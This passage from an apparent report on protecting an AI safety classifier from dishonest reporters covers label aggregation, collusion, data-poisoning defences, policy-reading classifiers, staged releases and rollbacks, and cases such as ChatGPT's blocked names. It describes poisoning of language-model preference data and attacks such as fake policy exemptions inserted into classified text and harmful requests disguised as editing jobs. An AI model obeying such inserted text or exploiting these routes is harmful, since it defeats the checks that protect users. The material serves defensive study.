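3. Recalculate the probability that each case is harmful, giving more weight to people with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Imagine that the method has found one reviewer to be right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and that harmful and harmless cases are equally common. The first reviewer calls a case harmful and the other two call it harmless. The odds that it is harmful are

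(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60)² ≈ 8.4

or a probability of about 89%. A majority vote would have given the opposite answer.

The method requires several people to label the same cases, but Tarnbrook's priority reporters almost never report the same conversation. Tarnbrook could use the method for its own reviewers, or send a shared set of cases to every reporter. The labelling test that reporters take to renew their status would provide such a set.

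*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to language models. Raters compare two answers and choose the better one or call a tie. The method estimates each rater's reliability, then gives less weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote gets an agreement score of 1 and a 3–2 split gets about 0.03. The training weights vary less than these scores, and even a complete split keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous vote. Models trained this way did better on alignment benchmarks than models trained with the standard methods.

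The method was designed to address inconsistency and would handle collusion badly. Five raters who had agreed on their answers beforehand would look unanimous and receive the largest weight.

### How colluding reporters defeat it

Dawid and Skene's method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, which makes sense only if labellers make their mistakes independently. Suppose five organisations label 100 cases. Two are honest, and each is right 90% of the time. The other three are anti-piracy agencies secretly working for one record company. They answer 80 cases correctly and give matching false answers on the other 20.

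The three agencies form the majority on every case, so the first guess matches their answers on all 100, and the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. The honest organisations match the guess on about 72 of the 80 cases where it is right and 2 of the 20 where it is wrong, so the method estimates their accuracy at 74%. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the agencies now outweigh everyone else.

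*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey of these methods, warns that collusion especially harms algorithms that assume workers label independently. Researchers have tried several remedies, but none on safety classifiers. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added simulated colluders until they supplied half of all labels. A vote that corrected for which workers answer which tasks held up better than a simple majority vote. But the simulated colluders were unusual in answering every task, and real ones could be more selective.

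*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sorts people into honest and adversarial groups, then combines the adversaries' answers into a single set before the final count. In the example, the three agencies would together have one vote against the two honest organisations. This works only if the sorting is right, and an honest minority can look as unusual as a dishonest one.

For severity ratings, *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) proposes dividing people into groups, averaging the ratings within each group and taking the median of those averages. If five groups' average ratings for a jailbreak are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0 on the 0-to-4 scale, the mean is 1.64 but the median is 1.1. Colluders spread across three of the groups could still move the median.

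Tarnbrook has an advantage over a website full of strangers because it can establish some answers itself. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a manager who checks a small number of items can pick out most of the good ones even if many raters lie, and that this number does not grow with the size of the crowd. If half the items are good, half the raters are reliable and the manager tolerates 10% bad items in the result, the formulas give 200 checks for the manager and 160,000 ratings for each rater, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are worst-case guarantees, and much less work may be enough in practice. But a hotline with three employees could not label anywhere near 160,000 cases, so the practical lesson is to include cases with known answers in every shared set. In the example, 20 such cases would probably include about four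 of the agencies' false answers.

### The influence limiter

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises a method that Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007 for systems that recommend books, films or websites. People were already paying for votes on such sites, and one attacker could open many accounts. The method, called an influence limiter, lets each rater change a prediction only as far as the rater's past contributions justify.

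Applied to Tarnbrook, the prediction would be the probability that a reported exchange is harmful. When a reporter makes a claim, the system calculates

new estimate = old estimate + b × (claim − old estimate)

where b is the reporter's reputation or 1, whichever is smaller. Suppose the old estimate is 0.1 and a reporter with a reputation of 0.05 claims 0.9. The new estimate is 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.14. Tarnbrook would not train on the exchange as a harmful example unless other evidence raised the estimate much further.

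Reputation changes once Tarnbrook learns the truth, counted as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. With squared error as the measure, the change is

b × [(truth − old estimate)² − (truth − claim)²]

If the exchange was harmful, the reporter gains 0.05 × (0.81 − 0.01) = 0.04 and has 0.09. If it was harmless, the reporter loses 0.04 and has 0.01 left. Claims that only repeat the existing estimate earn nothing, whereas under a simple precision score a reporter can build a perfect record by sending obvious cases that the classifier already catches. In *The Copied Item Injection Attack*, Oostendorp and Sami studied a similar trick on the discussion site Slashdot, where users could raise their reputation by copying comments that others had already rated highly.

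Reputation can't fall below zero, because the expression in square brackets is never less than −1 and b is never more than the reputation. So the harm a reporter does can't exceed the good it has already done plus its starting reputation. Resnick and Sami set the starting reputation at c/n, where n is the largest number of fake identities an attacker might have and c is the total damage the system can tolerate. Whatever the attacker's accounts do, their net damage over all items stays below c. The proof doesn't require any particular share of raters to be honest.

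This protection also limits the influence of honest newcomers. With c = 1 and n = 20, everybody starts at 0.05. If every report is like the example and proves correct, a newcomer needs six before its claims count in full. Raising n to 2,000 to prepare for that many fake identities lowers the starting value to 0.0005 and raises the number of reports needed to 13. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c, and that no method with the same guarantee can do fundamentally better. It follows that a useful system can't withstand an attacker with unlimited identities. This is a minor problem for Tarnbrook's vetted organisations but a serious one for its bounty, where a stranger can keep opening new accounts.

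The guarantee is harder to apply to a classifier because it covers only a claim's immediate effect on one estimate, while a training example is meant to change how the classifier handles later requests. Resnick and Sami left open the problem of attacks that mislead later raters. The SpamBayes attackers sent real spam, so the limiter would have raised their reputation while the filter learned to block ordinary mail.

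Review delays cause a smaller problem. If a review takes five days, a reporter could make 30 claims before Tarnbrook has judged any of them, using the same reputation to back all 30. Tarnbrook would have to set aside part of the reporter's reputation for each claim until it has judged that claim.

Tarnbrook also reviews every priority report before training on it, so the limiter would add little protection in routine cases. It would be most useful when reviewers have to rely on a claim they can't verify, such as the hotline's explanation of a code word, and for temporary blocks placed before the full review.

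### Separate classifiers and a vote

Tarnbrook could train its system so that no reporter can affect most of it, instead of judging reporters. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training examples into groups, trains one classifier on each and has the classifiers vote. Each example goes into only one group, so a bad example can corrupt only one vote.

Suppose 25 classifiers vote 18 to 7 that a request is harmless. If an attacker controls five of the groups, at most five votes can switch, and the request is still judged harmless by 13 to 12. A sixth switched vote would reverse the decision. In general, the decision stays the same as long as the number of corrupted groups is no more than half the winning margin, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. This holds whatever the attacker puts in the data, including examples with correct labels. But the limit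 depends on the vote for each request, and a single corrupted group could reverse a 13–12 vote. Votes that close are most likely for requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless.

Levine and Feizi assign individual examples to groups, which won't work for Tarnbrook because 50 variants of one report, scattered at random among 25 groups, would reach about 22 of the groups. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) solves this by assigning contributors instead of examples. A fixed calculation turns each contributor's permanent ID into a group number, so nobody can choose a group. In a test with handwritten digits, 1,000 contributors and 500 groups, the method guaranteed 81% accuracy even if 100 contributors were malicious.

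The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier trains on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 training images. They also tried a version in which every classifier trained on all the images but had labels only for its own group. "Tolerated" in the table means that at least half of the test images were still guaranteed a correct answer.

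| Groups | Accuracy, separate images | Added or removed images tolerated | Accuracy, shared images | Wrong labels tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 |

Sharing the images preserves most of the accuracy, but the guarantee then protects only against false labels. Tarnbrook could do something similar by training all 25 classifiers on the examples it generates from its own written rules and dividing only the outside reports among them. It would have to keep reporters' material out of the shared examples, because anything bad in them would reach every classifier.

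Later researchers have improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by using each example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both the original method and this version are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient training method.

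Voting also takes more computing, because every classifier has to read every request. The increase may be manageable. Anthropic's redesigned classifier system uses 3.5% of the computing of its older one, so 25 copies would use roughly 88% of what the older system needed, though Anthropic would lose most of the saving from the redesign.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, tried the approach on language models. They divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a small model. The combined system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. An attacker would typically have had to change at least 249 examples to make the system choose a particular wrong tool. The main results don't include a comparison with one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is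 unclear how much dividing the examples reduced accuracy. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay.

They also attacked models trained on Anthropic's public human preference data, altering 10% of the data to make the models produce content about chosen targets such as Tesla. In the worst case, the attack worked 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models. This is better than the theoretical guarantee, which for 20 voters covers at most ten altered examples. Each model may have had too few altered examples to learn from them. Like Levine and Feizi, they divided the data by example, so the guarantees would not cover a reporter whose variants landed in many groups.

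### When only one group knows the subject

A vote that stops one bad reporter from changing the outcome also stops a good one. If Tarnbrook has one hotline and 25 groups, 24 classifiers are trained without the hotline's reports. When a new code word appears, only the classifier trained on those reports detects it, and it is outvoted 24 to 1.

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura et al., 2026) tested a version of this problem on handwritten digits. Each of 100 contributors had examples of only two digits, with 20 contributors for each of five pairs. With no attackers, the vote was right on only 26.7% of the test images when each group contained contributors with the same pair, and on 90.2% when every group included all five pairs. Random grouping did almost as well (89.7%), but it could guarantee 80% accuracy against only two malicious contributors, compared with five for the mixed groups.

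Nakada and colleagues inferred each contributor's speciality from its data, and they acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this to influence its own placement. Tarnbrook already knows each reporter's speciality from the written mandates, but it doesn't have 20 hotlines. With 25 groups, it would need at least 13 independent child-protection reporters to win a vote. With five groups it would need three, but one corrupted group could overturn a 3–2 result.

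Tarnbrook could add the hotline's reports to the shared data once an independent expert has confirmed them. All the classifiers would then learn the code word, but the protection would come from the expert instead of the vote. No voting scheme can replace that confirmation when a subject has only one source.

### Finding reporters who act as one

Capping and voting depend on counting reporters correctly. A record label that reports through six agencies gets six caps, and if the agencies fall into different groups, it can overturn the 18–7 vote. Tarnbrook should therefore apply caps and assign groups using the admission terms, which count such agencies as one reporter. It should also make each reporter's group number permanent, or a reporter could leave and reapply until it got a more useful group.

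Some reporters will conceal their connections, but their mistakes may give them away. If two organisations are each right on 95% of shared test cases and make their mistakes independently, both will be wrong on

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of them, which is half a case in a set of 200. If they share eight mistakes, something connects them. It may be innocent, such as an ambiguous rule, a common training course or the same AI tool. Tarnbrook can ask them about it, but it doesn't need to prove a conspiracy before counting them as one source, because two organisations that make the same mistakes provide little more evidence than one. Clever colluders could answer the test cases honestly and coordinate only on real reports, so Tarnbrook should also compare the timing and wording of reports.

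### A reporter who waits a year

Suppose somebody takes a job at the hotline in order to plant one false report. Over the next year, the hotline submits 480 reports, all accurate. Then it falsely reports that the name of a support forum for abuse survivors is a code word for abuse material. Suppose also that this report passes Tarnbrook's checks and that Tarnbrook uses each method alone.

| Method | The hotline's standing after a year | Effect of the lie |
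|---|---|---|
| Cap of 200 examples | Same as on the first day | Up to 200 false examples |
| Weighting by record | Estimated precision of 0.996 | Almost full weight, and precision falls to 0.994 |
| Dawid and Skene | Rated right 99.6% of the time | Outweighs two reviewers who are each right 85% of the time |
| Influence limiter | Reputation of about 380 | Full influence, and reputation falls by 0.8 |
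| Vote of 25 classifiers | Same as on the first day | Changes one vote at most |

The cap works less well than expected because it applies to each reporter rather than each report. If the hotline sends no other reports that month and new examples replace old ones, the false report could fill the hotline's whole allowance. A second limit of five variants per report would prevent this.

Weighting reports by the reporter's record gives a reporter with a good record who lies more influence than a newcomer would have, and the lie barely lowers that record afterwards. Even if only the last 50 reports counted, the lie would lower the reporter's precision only from 0.97 to 0.95. In the Dawid and Skene row, the hotline's claim counts as one of three votes, and the method gives an 89% probability that the forum's name is a code word even though both reviewers disagree. Tarnbrook avoids this by having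 reviewers label the case without counting the reporter's claim as a vote.

The limiter's guarantee still holds, since the hotline has done far more good than harm. But after a year of reports like the earlier example, the hotline could tell more than 470 further lies at full influence. Tarnbrook could cap reputation at 1, which wouldn't reduce honest reporters' influence because b can't exceed 1 anyway. One lie or honest mistake would then reduce the hotline's reputation to 0.2, and it would need three correct reports to recover. The lie would still have its full effect, though, and the limiter weights all items equally, even though blocking a survivors' forum may matter more than dozens of routine reports.

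Only the vote limits the lie's effect well, but it does so by ignoring the hotline's record and, unfortunately, its expertise. Tarnbrook could get some of the same protection at lower cost by training a second classifier without the hotline's examples and comparing the two on ordinary traffic. If the classifiers disagreed about every request that names the forum, staff would know that the hotline's reports were the cause.

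Tarnbrook should therefore not give the hotline's reports extra weight in training because of its good record. It should also ask for independent confirmation whenever one reporter's claims would lead the classifier to block a named organisation or a common word, however reliable that reporter has been. The hotline's honest staff may find this insulting after 480 correct reports, so Tarnbrook should explain the rule when it admits the hotline.

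## Testing an update and undoing a bad one

Once Tarnbrook has confirmed a report, it can temporarily block a phrase or pattern, amend its written policy, set a new threshold, or retrain the classifier. A dishonest reporter could exploit each of these responses in a different way.

| Fix | Time to take effect | What it changes | How to undo it | How a reporter could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
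| Temporary block | Minutes to hours | Requests that match one phrase or pattern | Delete the entry | Get a harmless name or word onto the list |
| Amended policy | Hours if the classifier reads the policy, days to months if it has to be retrained | Everything the rule covers | Restore the old wording, and retrain if necessary | Argue for a rule that is too broad or a convenient exception |
| New threshold | Minutes | Every subject the classifier covers | Restore the old number | Send a flood of one kind of complaint |
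| Retraining | Days to weeks | Potentially any request | Return to an older version | Supply misleading examples |

The choice of fix depends mostly on what staff found. A single code word needs only a block, and a gap in the policy needs a new rule. A style of jailbreak needs retraining if it has too many variants for a list of phrases to cover. One report is rarely a good reason to change the threshold. If Tarnbrook lowered the threshold to catch a dozen coded requests for abuse material, it would also block more harmless requests, such as questions about chemistry homework.

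Tarnbrook will often block the phrase right away, retrain the classifier over the next two weeks, and then remove the block. The last step is easy to forget because an old block causes no visible trouble inside the company.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when the name David Mayer came up. They soon found more such names, including those of the Australian mayor Brian Hood, the American news anchor David Faber and the Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza. 404 Media reported the same errors for the American law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), a hard-coded filter stopped the answer before it reached the user. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's interface for developers.

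Hood's case is the best documented. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery, when Hood had exposed misconduct at a company. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. According to Ars Technica, the first name block may date from then, and complaints about false statements probably explain the others.

That fits Turley, whom ChatGPT had accused of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that never existed. It fits some of the others less well. Scorza had written about using EU privacy law to have personal data deleted. Zittrain had made no request and didn't know why his name was blocked, and nobody has explained why Faber's was. Mark Walters wasn't blocked, even though he had sued OpenAI for defamation. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge,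 and the reporter replied that the filter and its purpose were well established. The filter's existence seems beyond doubt, but the reason for each name is mostly guesswork.

OpenAI explained only one of them. It said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer", and it had lifted that block by 3 December. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reports that the company declined to say whether the name was connected to a theatre professor whom watch lists had confused with a Chechen rebel. A spokesman said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, but wouldn't discuss individual cases. The other names remained blocked at that point. In April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign group, asked about Turley and still got no answer.

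No priority reporter is known to have been involved, and a list of names is much cruder than a classifier. Still, the case shows how a quick block can go wrong. The block affected everyone who shared a listed name, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't get help sorting a class list. It also gave outsiders a way to interfere with other people's conversations. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website owner could have used a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading a page. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that the block had lasted more than a year and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

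Tarnbrook can avoid most of this by giving every block a case number, a written reason, a responsible employee and an expiry date. It should block a name only when it appears with the false claim, and should search a day's logs before adding the block to see what else it would stop. If the block concerns a person or organisation, Tarnbrook should tell them and let them appeal.

### Classifiers that read the policy

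Some classifiers can follow a new rule without retraining. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. The user gives the model a written policy and a piece of text, and the model returns a label with its reasoning. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* says developers can change the rules in hours instead of weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for nuanced subjects, for cases where good explanations matter more than speed, and for risks with too few examples to train on, which would include a new code word with three known examples.

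The models make a lot of mistakes when they have to apply many rules at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test of this with several policies. The larger model got every label right for 46.3% of the texts, the smaller one for 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal equivalent for 52.2%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. It also finds this kind of model too slow and expensive to run on everything, so it uses smaller classifiers to choose which content to run its internal model on.

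*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) is a harder test that pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third expresses similar rules in an invented vocabulary so a model can't rely on prior knowledge. The model has to name every rule the conversation broke and no others.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
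|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The first column looks worse than it is. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right in only

0.96¹⁶ ≈ 52%

of conversations. Deciding whether to block a request is easier than listing every broken rule. Language models also wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the correct answers. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. And there are stronger models now than GPT-5.5.

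The 2.0% is a more serious problem, because real policies are full of exceptions. Asking about one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions attached, raised it to 42.3%, so Tarnbrook should do the same if it has enough computing power. Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched keywords, for instance by treating a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own view. The models also applied exceptions because a single phrase seemed to fit. Results can also vary between runs. In *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026), a small model that chose which written rule applied to a request was right 100% of the time in one run and 97% in another.

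With a policy-reading classifier, a dishonest reporter only needs to get one sentence of the policy changed, rather than get dozens of bad examples into the training data. Suppose Tarnbrook's policy forbids reproducing "a substantial part of a protected work", and the rights-holder group persuades staff to change this to "any part". The classifier would immediately start blocking one-line quotations in school essays. Someone who wanted harmful answers would argue for an exception instead. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* considers a policy that exempts editing, which a user could exploit by disguising a harmful request as an editing job. The paper ranks the misuse rule above the exemption, and Tarnbrook should rank its own rules the same way.

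Users can also attack the classifier by adding a fake exemption to the text it reads. In one of OpenAI's chat tests, where a user's message tried to override the system's instructions, the larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. The results are a reason to try such attacks before relying on one of these classifiers, though the test didn't measure classification and OpenAI doesn't recommend using the models for chat.

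Written rules are easier to check than examples, because staff can compare two versions of a policy word by word but would struggle to spot one misleading example among 100,000. Reporters may suggest wording, but staff should write the rule and have it reviewed by someone who doesn't know who asked for it. Staff also need to test the rule, since a model may not apply it as they intended.

### Examples that no reporter supplied

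Tarnbrook can use the same tests for a new policy, a new threshold or a retrained classifier. It should start with a held-out test set that no reporter has contributed to. Staff can draw the examples from Tarnbrook's own traffic and from experts who file no reports, and label them under the written policy. If the hotline supplied both the training and test examples, any slang word it had misunderstood would be mislabeled in both, and the classifier would be scored as correct for repeating the mistake.

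Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose material was not used in training. This is stricter than testing on a random share of the examples, because one attacker's attempts tend to resemble each other. However, they also used the test data to choose how much weight to give each classifier in a combination, which can make a result look better than it is. This probably made little difference here, since equal weights did almost as well. Tarnbrook should keep one set of examples for adjusting the classifier and another for the final test.

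Before comparing the classifiers, the team set each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Otherwise a new version could appear to catch more harm just by blocking more of everything. Tarnbrook should stop the update if the new version misses more harmful examples than the old one at the same false-positive rate, or if it fails to fix the reported problem in variants that weren't used in training.

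### Checks by category

An overall score can improve while a small group of users loses the service. Suppose Tarnbrook tests the old and new versions on 20,000 harmless prompts:

| Language | Prompts | Wrongly blocked, old version | Wrongly blocked, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18,000 | 90 | 60 |
| Swahili | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| All others | 1,960 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 20,000 | 100 (0.50%) | 90 (0.45%) |

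An update could lower the overall false-positive rate and still block half of all harmless requests in Swahili. Similar gaps appear in published results. On a translated general-knowledge exam, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model averaged 80.9% across 14 languages but scored 60.2% in Yoruba. The exam tested the model in chat, so the gap in classification could be larger or smaller. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and larger classifiers to the same overall refusal rate, yet the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

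Tarnbrook should therefore test each subject, language and format separately, including formats such as computer code, tables and long conversations. It should also test how the classifier responds to the names of organisations, especially any that appear in the new reports. Staff can insert the name of the abuse survivors' forum into a set of harmless questions, then repeat the test with the names of several similar forums. If the classifier blocks only the questions that name the first forum, the update has made it react to that name.

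The number of prompts matters a great deal. Suppose a rise in false positives from 0.5% to 2% would be serious enough to stop the release. In a category with 200 harmless prompts, Tarnbrook would expect

200 × 0.005 = 1 error before and 200 × 0.02 = 4 errors after

Those numbers are too small to rely on. If Tarnbrook stopped the release at four errors, it would miss a real rise to 2% about 43% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it would expect 10 errors without the rise and 40 with it. If it then stopped the release at 20 errors, it would miss a real rise, or stop the release when there was no rise, less than 1% of the time.

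A perfect score can also mislead, because finding no errors in n independent prompts still allows an error rate of up to about 3 / n at 95% confidence. The same rule applied to hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. With no errors in 200 prompts, the rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, three times the starting rate, and it takes 2,000 prompts without an error to lower that limit to about 0.15%. The prompts must also be really different, since fifty rewordings of one question count for little more than one prompt.

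With 100 categories, Tarnbrook would need 200,000 prompts. A language model could write most of them from the harmless half of the policy, and reviewers would only have to check the ones that the classifier blocked, about 1,000 at a 0.5% rate. Finding enough harmful examples is harder. If Tarnbrook has only 60 examples of a rare kind of abuse and the classifier catches them all, it could still be missing 5% of that abuse.

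Testing many categories also produces false alarms. With 200 prompts in each and a limit of four errors, about two categories in 100 would reach the limit by chance even if the update had changed nothing. Staff should retest any category that raises an alarm on fresh prompts, and stop the update if the rise reappears. A gap between two names justifies stopping the update at once, since staff can see the cause by changing a single word.

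### From a silent run to full release

In a silent run, the new classifier scores live traffic but doesn't block anything. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reports is the share of requests the classifier flagged during this run, though it didn't refuse any of them. Anthropic's summary describes it as a rate for harmless queries, but some of the flagged requests may have been harmful.

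The requests on which the old and new versions disagree are the most useful to examine. Suppose that, out of a million requests a day, the new version would block 400 that the old one allows and allow 300 that the old one blocks. The number of blocked requests rises by only 100, but 700 decisions have changed. Reviewers should read a sample from each group without knowing which version made which decision.

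They should also look for names and phrases that turn up too often. The small software firm from the earlier example appears in one request in 20,000, so among 400 newly blocked requests we would expect

400 / 20,000 = 0.02

mentions of it, or practically none. If 50 of the 400 mention the firm, staff have found a problem that the overall refusal rate would have hidden. Tarnbrook should stop the update if one name, subject or language accounts for far more of the new blocks than its share of traffic and reviewers find those requests harmless. It should also stop if the requests it would newly allow include serious harm. The run should last at least a week, because people ask different things at weekends.

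A silent run can't show how people react to a block, so the next step is a limited release, for example to 1% of users. Tarnbrook should select by user rather than by request, because otherwise somebody could get past the new version by asking again. It will learn whether blocked users give up, reword their questions or complain, but not much about rare subjects, since at 10,000 requests a day the software firm's name would appear about once every two days.

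Another kind of limited release lets the new classifier decide only the clearest cases. *SIRF* (2026) describes this in a risk-control system for online content, rather than in an AI company's safety classifier. The new classifier rechecks cases that an older model has flagged. It acts against those it is most confident are bad, releases those it is most confident are innocent, and leaves the rest under the old system. It acted against about 10% of the flagged cases and released about a fifth of those the old model had flagged wrongly. *SIRF* reports no loss of accuracy over several months but gives no absolute numbers. The drawback for Tarnbrook is that this method would not test the cases near the boundary, where an update is most likely to go wrong.

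A limited release should end if reviewers uphold clearly more complaints per thousand users about the new version than about the old one, or if the new version lets through a dangerous answer the old one would have stopped. If the update is meant to fix a dangerous jailbreak, the temporary block has to stay in place for everyone during the limited release, because 99% of users still have the old classifier.

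After full release, Tarnbrook should keep the old classifier running silently for a few weeks so that it can compare the two and switch back within minutes. It should switch back if it sees any result that would have stopped the silent run or the limited release. Staff can remove the temporary block once they have checked that the new classifier catches the jailbreak without it.

### Tracing a bad report

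Suppose the false report about the survivors' forum enters Tarnbrook's training data in March, and staff discover it in June, after three more monthly updates. They need to know which versions it reached. For each version, Tarnbrook should keep:

- the classifier itself, with its threshold, its list of blocks and the exact wording of the policy
- the case number behind every training example, including generated variants
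- the model that wrote each variant or label, and which version of it
- the training software and settings, the test results and the name of whoever approved the release

Intake staff keep a separate file that links the case numbers to the reporter. Using that file, staff can find every example that came from the hotline and every classifier version trained on those examples.

The third item is easy to overlook. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from another classifier. If that classifier had learned from a bad report, the probe could have picked up the error through the labels. Searching the probe's training data for the report's case number would not have revealed this, because the report itself was not in that data.

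The quickest remedy is to go back to February's version. This also removes every good repair since then, so Tarnbrook would have to reopen some known jailbreaks or cover them with temporary blocks. Meanwhile it can prepare a proper replacement:

1. Remove the false report and its variants, together with any labels, rules or test examples that depended on it.
2. Set aside the hotline's other reports until someone has rechecked them. Reports that an independent expert has already confirmed can stay.
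3. Train again from a copy of the model that predates the first suspect example. Extra training on clean data may leave part of the problem behind, as Souly and colleagues found with backdoors.
4. Repeat all the release tests, with extra prompts about the forum and anything else the hotline reported.

If Tarnbrook uses 25 separate classifiers that vote, and it kept the hotline's reports in their own group, it has to retrain only the classifier that received them, whereas a single classifier would need complete retraining. Two training runs on identical data can give slightly different classifiers, so staff should train several copies with the hotline's data and several without it before blaming the hotline for a difference.

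Removing data works only if Tarnbrook knows what to remove. The hotline may have sent one lie among 481 reports, and deleting them all would remove most of what the classifier has learned about child abuse. Tarnbrook may be unable to recheck the reports if the original conversations have been deleted. Deleting the hotline's reports also wouldn't undo all of their influence. A reviewer who accepted the hotline's explanation of a code word may have used it to label other organisations' reports, and another company may have copied the example.

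Retraining also cannot help the survivors who asked about the forum between March and June and got no answer. Tarnbrook can restore access, tell the forum what happened and publish the dates, but some of those people will not ask again.

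## Finding and correcting bias toward powerful reporters

Staff can at least find and remove a false report like the one about the survivors' forum. But even if every report in its training data is true, Tarnbrook's classifier can still go wrong because other reports never arrived.

Reporting bias favours well-funded groups and the languages their staff read. It also hides false positives, because most people reword a blocked request or give up instead of reporting the block.

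At the middle threshold in the opening table, whose counts are invented, a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless requests a day and misses 100 harmful ones. False positives are 91% of its errors, yet almost all the reports from Tarnbrook's priority reporters are about misses. The two kinds of error shouldn't get equal attention, because missing a request for abuse material matters far more than blocking a question about a poem. But if staff hear only about misses, each update will probably block a little more than the last.

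Two disputes at Meta and one over AI video tools give some idea of how this works in practice. The Meta disputes concern social media posts, so their lessons apply to classifiers only by analogy.

### London police and drill music

In January 2022 an Instagram account with fewer than 1,000 followers posted 21 seconds of "Secrets Not Safe" by the rapper Chinx (OS). The track is drill, a kind of rap popular with young Black people in Britain, in which boasting about local violence is conventional. London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta, which owns Instagram, to review everything that contained the track. *UK drill music* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes what happened next.

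Meta removed the post and 52 others, including the rapper's own. It also added the clip to a bank of banned media, and its software then removed another 112 copies. The removals put the rapper's account over the violation limit, so Meta disabled it and later deleted it permanently, while the Board's case was still open.

Meta's rule against "veiled threats" requires both a reference to violence and local knowledge suggesting that it could lead to harm. The police pointed out the track and supplied the local knowledge. Meta's staff thought "mash" meant cannabis, while the Board's experts thought it meant a gun. The staff's reading made the lyrics milder, but they still found a threat, which suggests that they relied heavily on the police. The Board decided that Meta didn't have enough evidence of a credible threat. It noted that the full track was still on streaming services and that it had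 seen no sign that the track had led to violence.

The Board also used a freedom of information request to find out how often the police did this. In the year to May 2022, they sent social media and streaming companies 992 requests about music, all of them about drill, and 879 (89%) led to removals. Meta received 28 of the requests and removed content in response to 24. The police supplied these figures in January 2023 to correct the much lower ones in the Board's published decision. In its note on the correction, the Board describes its questions as being about drill. If they were, it's less striking that every request concerned drill, though the decision treats the figure as covering all music.

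The police had a serious argument for removing the video. City AM's *Meta’s independent board overturns police requested music video ban* reports their claim that it could contribute to violence offline. The Board called the anxiety about gun and knife crime understandable. Such crime also falls disproportionately on Black communities, so ignoring real threats in drill would not be fairer to them. Meta said it judges content by the same rules whoever reports it. It cited a think tank's claim that about a quarter of London's gang murders were linked to drill, but later acknowledged that criminologists had criticised the report. Index on Censorship, a free-expression group, called Meta the police's apparent "side man".

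The Board has the better argument about this track. The 89% is only a removal rate, so it doesn't measure how often the police were right about the other tracks.

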